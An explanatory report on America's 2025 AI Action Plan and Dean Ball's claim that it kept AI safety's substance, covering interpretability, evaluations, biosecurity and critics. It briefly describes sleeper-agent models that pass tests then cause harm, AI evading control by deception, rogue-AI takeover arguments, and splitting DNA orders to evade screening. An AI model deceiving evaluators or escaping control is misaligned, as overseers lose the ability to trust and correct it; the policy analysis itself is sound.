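# Dean Ball's claim that America's AI Action Plan kept the substance of AI safety

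## What did Dean Ball say about safety in the Action Plan?

The White House published America's AI Action Plan, a 28-page policy document titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It replaced Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order that month directed Trump's staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI, which took them about 180 days, by Lawfare's count. The plan recommends more than 90 policy actions for federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its three formal authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting; David Sacks, the president's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

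Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent four months at OSTP in 2025, was the main staff drafter of the Action Plan. He has defended it against some critics who call it reckless about the dangers of AI. The claim that the plan kept the substance of AI safety is a summary of his defence, not a quotation. Ball has said, more narrowly, that the plan tries to deal with the risks of AI without wrecking the industry, and that it shares some technical priorities with the Biden administration.

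### How Ball drafted the plan

Before joining OSTP in April 2025, Ball worked at think tanks and wrote Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter he started in January 2024. After the 2024 election he published recommendations for the next administration, which led to conversations with Kratsios. Ball wrote in his farewell post, *Know Thyself*, that Kratsios had asked him to "lead the drafting" of the Action Plan.

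Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a September 2025 interview, that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. In Washington, the person who holds the pen decides between agencies' conflicting comments on a draft. By late April, two or three weeks into the job, Ball had a text about 75% similar to the published one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview of 13 August 2025, he compared that early text to a blurry image that the agencies' comments later sharpened.

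The White House usually brings together every agency with a stake in a policy and shares drafts among them. Ball instead sent each agency the passages that concerned it, along with the other actions under the same objective, so that 20 or perhaps 40 small negotiations ran in parallel. Offices inside the White House saw the whole text about a month ahead. The agencies got it at the last minute, and Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He wanted to prevent leaks and keep the entire federal government from commenting on the entire strategy.

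Most agencies could improve the wording of their own items but had little chance to object to how the document as a whole balanced speed and caution. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing body, was an exception. So many actions name it that it received nearly the whole document. The White House set the balance, and Ball played a larger part in that than most.

The plan is also not binding. It contains no "shalls", Ball told Statecraft, and Trump did not sign it, though he did sign the executive orders released with it. Each safety item is therefore a strong recommendation, and its effect depends on whether an agency wants to act on it and has the money.

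### What Ball said in 2025

Ball's first public account of the plan hardly touched on safety. In his launch post of 23 July, Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan*, he described the innovation pillar as a matter of removing red tape and spreading AI through the economy and government. The only danger he mentioned was foreign misuse, which the third pillar was partly meant to address: "to prevent adversaries from misusing the technology to harm Americans". He did not mention interpretability (research into what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs), evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) or biosecurity, although defenders of the plan point to its passages on all three. The post shows which parts of the plan Ball, who drafted it for the administration, chose to promote, but the omissions are weak evidence about his private priorities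 because he was still a White House official and was writing to promote the plan.

Ball left on 11 August. In his farewell post he wrote that the private sector would lead in developing American AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance", and that the plan rested on a belief in broad consensus for a commonsense agenda. The same day he recorded an interview with two law professors, which aired on 15 August. In it he described the drafting as finding a path that all the coalitions on the right could accept (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025, *Navigating AI Policy*). A safety passage had to be acceptable both to libertarians in technology, who wanted few rules, and to other conservatives, who distrusted the large technology companies.

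Ball went into more detail in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Discussing a measure against fake video and images as evidence in court, he said that "it's in the innovation section for a reason". He argued that people would not trust AI if they came to know it as the technology that made justice impossible, so the measure belonged with adoption. This fits his wider view that reliability helps AI to spread. Out of context, the quote could be misread as a general statement that the plan deliberately placed its safety measures under innovation. The remark has nothing to do with catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

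Later in the interview the host, Nathan Labenz, asked how much continuity there was between the Biden and Trump administrations. Ball's answer is the closest he came to saying that the plan kept something. He first described differences he thought were large, including a friendlier attitude to exporting chips and no attempt to steer the political content of models through regulation. But "interpretability is important to us", he said, and it had been important to Biden's people too. He compared being surprised at this to being surprised that both parties use the concept of interest rates when they regulate finance. He put biosecurity in the same category. He had praised the Biden administration's 2024 framework for synthesis screening, under which makers of custom DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. He said that a rewrite he had worked on would strengthen it.

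Ball's claim is about shared concepts, and he gave no spending figures. Two administrations can both consider interpretability important while one spends ten times as much on it as the other. He predicted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would invest significantly in interpretability and control, because the military needs to know whether a model changes its answers when it can tell who is asking. He also said that the new administration had a very different posture towards the technology, and that "vibes actually do matter a great deal".

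In the Statecraft interview, the interviewer asked Ball what criticism of the plan he had expected. He said he had expected every kind, including that it worried too much about risk, too little, or about the wrong risks. He thought the press would broadly portray it as reckless, and said that readers of the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* would learn that "it's a reckless plan that doesn't care about safety". The interviewer had not had that impression. Ball then said that he had perhaps meant only the *Times*, and agreed that the reception had been good. The exchange was about newspapers and politics, and although Ball plainly thought the label unfair, he did not use the plan's contents to rebut it.

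Ball gave a more useful standard for judging the plan earlier in the same interview. He said most government strategies only state that AI will bring benefits and risks, then list the risks. His plan was supposed to name two to six actions under each objective that agencies could take immediately with their existing powers and budgets. By that standard, the substance of safety would lie in assigned tasks, and expressions of concern would count for little.

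On 24 September Ball recorded a long interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with close ties to the AI safety community. Wiblin asked where the American right was heading on AI. Ball replied that he was trying to work out an agenda that addressed the risks responsibly "without destroying the enterprise of AI", and that "the Action Plan is an attempt to do that". This is the closest any of his 2025 statements comes to the claim in its usual form, though he describes the plan only as an attempt.

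A stronger version of the claim in the same conversation came from Wiblin. He listed interpretability, the deliberate study of deceptive models and the monitoring of AI systems as things that anyone should favour. He then suggested that Ball had looked for such obvious wins while writing the plan, and had ended up with "a lot of support for this exact sort of technical work". Ball agreed with this generous description, saying "Yeah", and added that a choice between more safety and more acceleration would come one day, but that safety engineering was still too primitive to force it. Elsewhere he volunteered that the plan identifies needs in biosecurity and cybersecurity. He also said that it had probably missed the issue of children's safety, "though there are reasons that it did that", but did not give the reasons.

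Others have put the case more firmly than Ball. Labenz, introducing his interview, called the plan "broadly accelerationist" (in favour of fast development with few restraints) and praised its investments in evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability as prudent. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the same three items in its *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, along with the capacity to respond to AI incidents. He described the plan as more oversight of AI systems with a hands-off approach to firm regulation. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* called the plan "surprisingly encouraging" compared with what many people had feared.

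### Which risks Ball takes seriously

Whether a plan keeps the substance of safety depends on which dangers a reader has in mind. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%, maybe 90%. But he said the risk of a model going rogue and turning on humanity "seems low to me", though not zero.

He gave two main reasons. First, an AI that wanted resources and power would have better options than violence, since the most successful conquerors of the modern era are companies, and war is expensive for everyone. Second, intelligence alone cannot move physical objects, and connecting AI to enough machinery for a takeover would take decades. He noted that some American nuclear submarines will not retire until the 2050s. Wiblin objected that an AI would not need an uprising if the armed forces had already handed it most decisions. Ball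 answered that in his experience the government's problem was getting the military to use AI at all.

The first reason is the weaker one, because trade beats conquest only when the other side has something to offer. Later in the interview, Ball describes a possible future in which AI does nearly all cognitive work and most people have little to sell. He finds that future frightening, and thinks of it as a slow shift of economic power rather than a rogue machine. To protect against it, he suggests widely available open-source AI, which he fears early regulation would harm.

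Misuse is another matter. "How could you not believe in the catastrophic misuse hypothesis?" he asked Wiblin. To people who would leave the problem to the courts, he pointed out that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is not much use. His answer to biological weapons is a series of imperfect defences:

- AI companies monitor how people use their models, build in safeguards, and can reach law enforcement quickly.
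- Makers of DNA and RNA screen both the sequence and the customer. A determined attacker can get round this. If the rule covers orders above 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), the attacker can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them.
- Public health bodies watch for new pathogens, and buildings have better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light.
- Manufacturers can produce and distribute a tailored vaccine at short notice.

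Ball said he had worked on some small parts of this in government. His view of when government should act also explains what he thought a plan could sensibly include. He believes government should mostly react to problems, except where the threat is well defined. His example is quantum computing. Mathematicians know that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so it makes sense to replace the encryption now. He considers biosecurity and cybersecurity similar, though more diffuse. For AI as a whole he would wait, because a law based on a forecast he holds with 60 or 70% confidence could lock in a mistake.

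Wiblin, who puts the risk of a rogue AI at around 10%, proposed more interpretability research, work on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend), transparency rules for companies, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these would help in many futures. On his view, then, a plan can contain much of what matters without discussing loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it.

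A reader who takes loss of control more seriously may accept every one of those items and still think they are too little. Ball said that if rogue AI were the main threat, governments would have to license computing power as they do uranium, and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He gave this as a reason not to assume the threat, because such controls would restrict liberty so much. Wiblin thought he was ignoring a wide middle ground. Ball does favour some measures in that middle ground, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and he supported SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI risks. These personal views are not evidence of what the federal plan contains.

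### Ball's interest in the matter

Ball helped draft the plan he is judging. By his own account, he had no policy disagreement with the White House when he left for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He moved partly because he thought he could help the plan more from outside. In June 2026 he announced that he would join OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team, which advises the company's leaders on frontier AI policy. OpenAI benefits from a federal policy with few binding rules. Ball's statements about the plan's approach to risk came at least eight months before the announcement, so the job alone cannot explain them, but it affects how much weight to give what he says from now on.

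Ball has kept the right to write independently, and he criticises the administration. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he would have resigned over the Pentagon's decision to declare the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he thinks senior officials have departed from the spirit of the plan. This is good evidence that he is independent of the White House, but it is weaker evidence that he is unbiased about the plan, because he judges the officials against it.

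In the same interview he called the plan "strange hermeneutics". He said he had written it for people in Washington in 2025 and for the same people a year or two later, when he expected them to take advanced AI more seriously and hoped they would read the text differently. As the drafter, Ball is the best source on what he intended, but an agency official reading the plan can rely only on its wording.

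## What does the plan ask for on interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity?

The Action Plan gives federal agencies specific tasks on interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity, but it sets no budget or deadline for any of them and places no safety duty on AI companies. The passages on interpretability and evaluations are in the innovation pillar, and those on testing frontier models and on biosecurity are at the end of the diplomacy and security pillar. Together they contain 15 of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions, counting one that appears twice word for word. The plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", though its introduction adds a general aim of preventing the misuse and theft of advanced technology and watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

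### Interpretability, control and robustness

The plan's case for interpretability research is practical. Engineers know roughly how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes it hard to predict what a given system will do, and so hard to use advanced AI in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. Breakthroughs would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security. There are three recommended actions:

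- DARPA leads a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. It works with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.
- The government gives the same subjects priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which OSTP leads.
- The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners coordinate a hackathon. Researchers from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws.

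In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) expected each of these to be useful for the security of frontier AI. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

The plan does not define "control" or "adversarial robustness". DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) cites the first action as the source of its research priorities. According to NSF, control research under these priorities should produce verifiable evidence that today's models stay within set bounds and lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". NSF says robustness research should make AI resilient by design.

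NSF's description of control comes close to the problem of loss of control, which the plan never mentions. The DARPA action is worded loosely enough that an agency could use it to support work on rogue AI or limit it to making military systems dependable. Ball may have had this sort of wording in mind when he said he hoped officials would later read the plan differently.

### Evaluations and the testing of frontier models

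In the innovation pillar, evaluations are mainly a way to find out whether AI works. The plan describes them as a tool for measuring performance and reliability in regulated industries, and suggests that regulators should in time explore using them when they apply existing law. It recommends five actions:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, publishes guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own work and for compliance with the law.
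- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies support research on how to measure and evaluate models.
- CAISI hosts meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned.
- The Energy Department and NSF invest in testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings for trying out AI in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare.
- The Commerce Department convenes the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations, to develop new measurement techniques.

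Only some of the list is clearly safety work. The testbeds, for example, are partly meant to help researchers bring new systems to market. Research on measurement is more clearly safety work, because reliable testing for dangerous abilities depends on it. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins considers it a foundation for independent biosecurity testing.

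In a separate passage on frontier models, the plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks by helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It adds that because American models are the most advanced, their risks are likely to appear later in foreign adversaries' models.

CAISI would lead the evaluation of frontier systems for these risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with help from agencies that have relevant expertise. It would also work with the national security agencies to examine adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. It would look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider change how a system behaves), and compare American and foreign capabilities. NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence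 agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions would build and update national security evaluations.

This is the plan's most direct commitment on dangerous AI. But "in partnership" means the developer has to agree, and critics argue that voluntary testing is too weak. The plan also specifies no response if CAISI finds something alarming. It sets no level of risk at which a company should delay a release and gives CAISI no power to order a delay.

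The tests could also miss a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Hopkins raises the case of a "sleeper agent", a model that a hostile state builds to give the right answers in CAISI's evaluations and do harm once it is on the market. Hopkins thinks the action on backdoors could address this.

The infrastructure pillar also covers cybersecurity and incident response. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI security threats. The Director of National Intelligence would publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. The government's cybersecurity agency would revise its incident playbooks so that security chiefs consult AI officers and CAISI. The aim is to limit the damage to essential services when AI systems fail. Bullock liked this because it makes the country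 more resilient without directly burdening innovation.

### Biosecurity and synthesis screening

The plan says that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, and its main response to that risk is synthesis screening. The Biden administration's 2024 framework asked suppliers of custom DNA and RNA to attest that they checked both the sequence and the customer. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* says they also had to attest that they reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met basic information security requirements.

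Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that both Biden and Trump made buyers' federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. This gives suppliers that want university customers a commercial reason to screen, but the condition does not apply to buyers without federal funding.

The first biosecurity action would require every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research to use suppliers and synthesis tools with robust screening and customer checks. It also calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", but names no lead agency. Under the second, OSTP would bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data to spot fraudulent or malicious customers. The third repeats the sentence in the frontier models passage about building national security evaluations.

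Much of the first action was already government policy. In May 2025, eleven weeks before the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework and required agencies that fund life science to ensure that researchers buy from suppliers that follow the new version. An institution that breaks the terms can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether the new framework existed.

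The plan is broader than the order in that it covers institutions with federal funding for any scientific research, and its wording could be read to include purchases they make with private money. But it has no action on buyers without federal funding. The order called for a strategy to achieve screening there too, with a proposal for new legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers.

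Suppliers need to share data because of the loophole Ball described, in which a buyer splits a dangerous sequence among several companies and none of them sees the whole. Hopkins writes that suppliers cannot tell whether a fragment could be combined with others, and that the 2024 framework did not fully address the problem.

Hopkins proposes that NIST designate a third party to run a shared database, to which suppliers would report possible split orders and other suspicious behaviour. The third party would look for matches. To protect privacy, suppliers could not search the database or see what their competitors' customers had ordered. The plan's wording mentions only malicious customers, not split sequences. A system that shared only the names of rejected buyers would fit that wording but would not detect harmless-looking fragments ordered under different names.

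Hopkins praised the screening requirement, the data sharing and CAISI's role in biosecurity testing. The Center had recommended versions of all three to the government, so it was partly welcoming its own advice. Hopkins also described several gaps, mostly as points to fix when agencies carry out the plan:

- **Pandemics.** CAISI should concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Dozens of broad biosecurity tests would be hard to pay for and could draw attention to smaller risks.
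- **Biological AI models.** Chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, whereas some models trained on biological data could also make the worst attack worse. Hopkins wants CAISI to identify the few that need testing and approach their developers. The plan mentions such models only as something that new genetic data would help to train.
- **Datasets.** The plan suggests sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands. Hopkins wants exceptions or controlled access for data on potential pandemic pathogens.
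- **Cloud laboratories.** The plan recommends investing in automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. Hopkins wants customer checks, verification of samples and records of experiments in place before a national network opens.

The last two gaps are in the plan's passages on science, which promote new data and new laboratories. Those passages recommend secure computing for restricted federal data but attach no biosecurity conditions to the sequencing programme or the laboratories.

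### Money, deadlines and legal force

The plan recommends that agencies spend money they already have on interpretability and biosecurity, but it does not fund either. The headings on both topics use the word "invest", but none of the safety passages includes a sum or a request to Congress for one. Ball wrote in the Hyperdimensional launch post that agencies would rely on "existing funding and statutory authorities". Some supporters nonetheless describe the plan as paying for safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the interpretability passage "a call for major investment", and Labenz also praised the plan's investments.

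That can be enough for an agency like DARPA, which routinely starts research programmes. It is a bigger problem for tasks that need new spending. Hopkins expects the database for split orders to need money from Congress. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), endorsed the plan's emphasis on biosecurity and made funding NIST and CAISI its first recommendation.

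The four passages give no timing except for meetings at least twice a year. Ball's post gave the whole plan one to three years. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin, says Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. Neither schedule is in the plan.

Ball was also right that the plan contains no "shalls". It does use words like "require", but a recommendation to require something binds nobody until an agency or the president acts on it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, called the plan's key items "proposals" and noted that Trump signed three executive orders to put some of them into effect. Those orders covered permits for data centres, AI exports and ideological bias in the models the government buys. Of the subjects in this section,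 only synthesis screening was covered by a binding presidential order, the one from May.

### What the plan kept from Biden's order

In January 2025 Trump told his advisers to review everything the government had done under Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Items from that order that reappear in the plan are therefore more likely to be there by choice than by inertia. The table compares the plan with Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023).

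| Subject | Biden's order (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | NIST develops tests and guidance, work that the AI Safety Institute later took on | CAISI, the renamed institute, leads national security testing | Kept, under a new name |
| Developers' duty to report safety tests | Companies must give the government their results | CAISI tests models in partnership with companies | Dropped |
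| Synthesis screening | Federal life-science funding depends on using screened suppliers, which may simply attest that they comply | Federally funded institutions must use screened suppliers, with enforcement and data sharing | Kept, with enforcement changed and data sharing new |
| Safety research | Testbeds and guidance on safety testing, but no interpretability programme | DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | New |

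The largest loss is the reporting duty. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their red-teaming results. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Trump ended the requirement when he revoked the order, six months before the plan came out, and the plan did not restore it.

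Biden's rule set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This is relevant to the gap that Hopkins found, because the rule would have covered Evo 2, the largest biological model at the time of the guide. Evo 2 used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than 20 times the biological threshold but only about a fortieth of the general one. Under the plan, its developers can decide whether to work with CAISI.

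Trump's officials kept Biden's biosecurity policy and proposed to make it stricter, which supports Ball's claim. On interpretability, the plan is more specific than Biden's order, which mentions AI's "opacity" but sets up no programme to reduce it. Ball's remark that interpretability mattered to Biden's officials too may still be fair, because the order was not their only policy. Hopkins, for example, quotes a 2023 federal research strategy that called for work on trustworthy and safe AI.

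The safety sections of Biden's order didn't specify funding amounts either, but they were firmer than the plan on timing, with deadlines for most tasks, usually between 90 and 270 days.

It was also more explicit about loss of control. Its definition of a high-risk model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for self-replication. The plan's closest equivalents are the phrase "AI control systems" in the DARPA action and the search for malicious behaviour in adversaries' models.

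## Do the critics show that the plan is accelerationist?

The critics show that the Action Plan is accelerationist in its aims. It treats faster development and wider use of AI as the goal, and most rules as obstacles. Their best evidence is that the plan uses federal money and legal powers to speed AI up, but relies on research and voluntary testing to make it safe. The critics do not show that the plan ignores catastrophic risks, and several of the groups that worry most about those risks welcomed it.

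### The passages that favour speed

The Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The government would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began under Biden. It would try to change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

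The same passage puts pressure on the states. Agencies would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI money, and limit the award if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. Earlier that month the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The plan does not revive the moratorium and says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws", but it does not define which laws are prudent and which are burdensome.

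Experts disagreed about how much pressure this would create. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the administration was using federal funds to get an effect similar to the moratorium's. He expected the money at stake to grow as the government adopted more AI. Bullock found hardly any significant AI funding that states could lose, and doubted that the FCC's powers over telecommunications could override many state laws. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a public conversation a week after the launch, Kratsios agreed that the tools were weak, calling them "pretty niche". But he said the lasting solution was for Congress to override state laws, so the administration wanted more than the plan could deliver.

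The plan recommends revising NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide for organisations that build or use AI, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes a statement from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who saw no reason to weaken the framework by deleting references to real risks. The change does not concern weapons or loss of control, so it matters most to readers who count discrimination and misinformation as safety problems.

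The plan also promises "a supportive environment for open models", which anyone can download and modify. Some safety researchers worry about such models because developers cannot recall them after release or stop users from removing their safeguards. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models. But this passage does not divide the plan's supporters from its critics. Jain listed it among the plan's good points. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that a Commerce Department report under Biden also described many benefits of open models but left open the option of restricting them later. He thought the plan arguably left that option open too.

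The slogan on construction is "Build, Baby, Build!" The plan would exempt some data centre projects from environmental review, open federal land to them, and reduce rules under the clean air and clean water laws.

Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommended actions in the plan. The passages on rules and states, political content, open models and construction permits contain 20 of them, and the four safety passages contain 15. By a rough estimate, the first group fills a little over three of the plan's 23 pages of main text, and the safety passages a little over two. Most of the other 68 actions promote AI, for example by training workers, bringing AI into government and the armed forces, or exporting it. A few, such as those on cybersecurity and incident response, also help with safety.

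The count therefore does not support the idea that safety is a token addition to a long list of deregulation. But it weights every action equally, and only the first of the two groups got any of the binding orders Trump signed at the launch.

### Companies have no duty to test

Transformer pointed out that better methods of evaluation are useful only if companies evaluate their models, and that nothing obliges them to do so.

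Defenders can reply that the government still learns a great deal from voluntary testing. Nonnecke goes further in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, an analysis for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and compares the plan's evaluations to drug approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison is too generous, because the plan's testing is voluntary, while a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

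In June 2026 Ball admitted that the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance, a subject he had worked on before and after his time in government. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this was because the range of acceptable opinion inside the administration was narrow at the time, and because he thought much of AI governance should come from new laws, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do. He said the plan could have included more on what to do when AI becomes frightening and on "how not to panic".

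The second reason explains only part of the silence. Biden had used an executive order to create a duty to report safety tests, so a president could at least attempt one without a new law. The first reason partly supports the critics, because it means that politics kept out material the drafter considered relevant.

Kratsios argued more directly against Biden's rule, telling CSIS that its general threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations was a number "pulled out of thin air" and that more than 33 models had already passed it. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, which can soon cover many more models than intended, but a weaker one against imposing any duty at all, because Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to change the criteria.

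He also said that regulators should deal with AI in the fields they know. The FDA would regulate AI in medical diagnosis, for example, and the Transportation Department would regulate it in cars. This works for a product with one use but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon. No single industry regulator is responsible for that ability, so it is left to CAISI's voluntary tests.

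The administration also opposed such duties abroad. The plan criticises "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct in international bodies. Kratsios complained that the European Union had American companies "over the barrel of a gun" by threatening them with stricter treatment under its AI Act if they did not sign its code of practice. The critics are right that the administration chose not to include such a duty in the plan.

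### General AI and loss of control

Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. Transformer added that the plan conspicuously avoided artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Kleinman also called parts of the plan a step in the right direction, and the plan as a whole "at best a start".

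A defender could answer that research on control would help with a rogue system whatever the plan calls it.

Ball answered that he had written partly for later readers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had pictured Washington's officials when they were "30% more AGI pilled", or more convinced that artificial general intelligence was coming, and then 50%. He accepted that this could sound like "five-dimensional chess", but said it came from the nature of the task. He said that with two more months he would have worked on tying the plan's objectives into a single strategy. He also thought the plan should have been more explicit that it was about AI agents that can carry out all kinds of tasks.

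As an example of a hidden meaning, Ball said that one passage refers to the military taking over all the country's data centres in a national crisis. The passage recommends agreements with cloud companies to give the Defense Department "priority access to computing resources" in an emergency. An official could reasonably read this as a contract for extra capacity. If the plan's ideas about advanced AI depend on readings like Ball's, most officials will not find them.

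Ball thought career civil servants and junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well. But he said cabinet secretaries mostly react to events and do not ask what they should do under the plan. A crisis over advanced AI is likely to reach those secretaries, and a plan that does not openly discuss loss of control would give them little help. Kleinman's criticism therefore holds, but it shows only that the plan omits an important risk, not that it is reckless about every risk.

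### Research promises without budgets

Transformer said that nobody knew how much the government would spend on interpretability and robustness, and warned that the promises could turn out to be "little more than lip service". The plan contains no new money for either field.

CNAS suggested how the passage could still have an effect. Withers wrote that the national security agencies have a crucial role in sending "a demand signal" for systems that are interpretable, controllable and robust. If the Pentagon will buy only models whose behaviour it can predict, companies have a commercial reason to do the research themselves. This depends on the Pentagon keeping to that standard when a less predictable model is more capable. The plan also urges the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively", which gives the Pentagon a reason to relax the standard.

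Kratsios did not offer a budget either. Asked about plans for Congress, he told CSIS that he did not think the administration necessarily had any priorities. He mentioned funding for AI research in general, and said Congress had an opportunity to give CAISI a basis in law.

The lack of new funding hinders the plan's research promises more than its deregulation. An agency can withdraw a rule or close an investigation with its existing staff, but a serious research programme needs years of grants and equipment. The plan therefore favours deregulation even if its drafters wanted both equally, so this imbalance does not prove that the research promises were insincere.

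### Workers, consumers and civil rights

The harshest critics mostly worried about other harms. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 organisations the day before the official plan came out. The coalition included unions such as the Service Employees International Union, environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth, and the civil rights group Color of Change. It wanted AI policy to put good jobs, safe online spaces for children, and clean and affordable energy ahead of corporate profits.

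The coalition's members had not yet seen the final White House plan when their statement said that "Big Tech interests" had written it. After the plan came out, AI Now Institute's co-director Sarah Myers West repeated the charge in the institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*, saying the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires".

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded on the day the plan came out with *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, which called the plan "a reckless blueprint". It warned that families would pay higher electricity bills to subsidise data centres, and that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and keeping federal money. The group's co-president Robert Weissman wanted guardrails against discrimination, concentrated wealth, damage to the climate and, last on his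 list, catastrophic risks.

Parts of that statement go beyond the plan's text. It said the plan revoked Biden's AI order, but Trump had revoked it six months earlier. It also said states would have to scrap consumer protections to get federal money, but the plan asks agencies to consider state rules and limit funding in some cases. A week later, *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025) made Public Citizen's case more carefully. It argued that the review of the Federal Trade Commission's cases could weaken consumer protection. It also warned that the plan's "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI tools under a regulator's supervision, might work as exemptions unless companies had to disclose results and limit harm.

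The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, also said the plan would hurt the communities most at risk of discrimination by algorithms. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused the plan of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America summed it up as "deregulation at all costs" in *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

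The claim that industry wrote the plan has less support than the claim that the plan serves industry. Ball drafted it, and Kratsios told CSIS that the government received 10,000 responses to its request for ideas, from civil society as well as AI companies. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) does quote praise from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives. But this praise shows only that companies expect to benefit from the plan, not that they wrote it.

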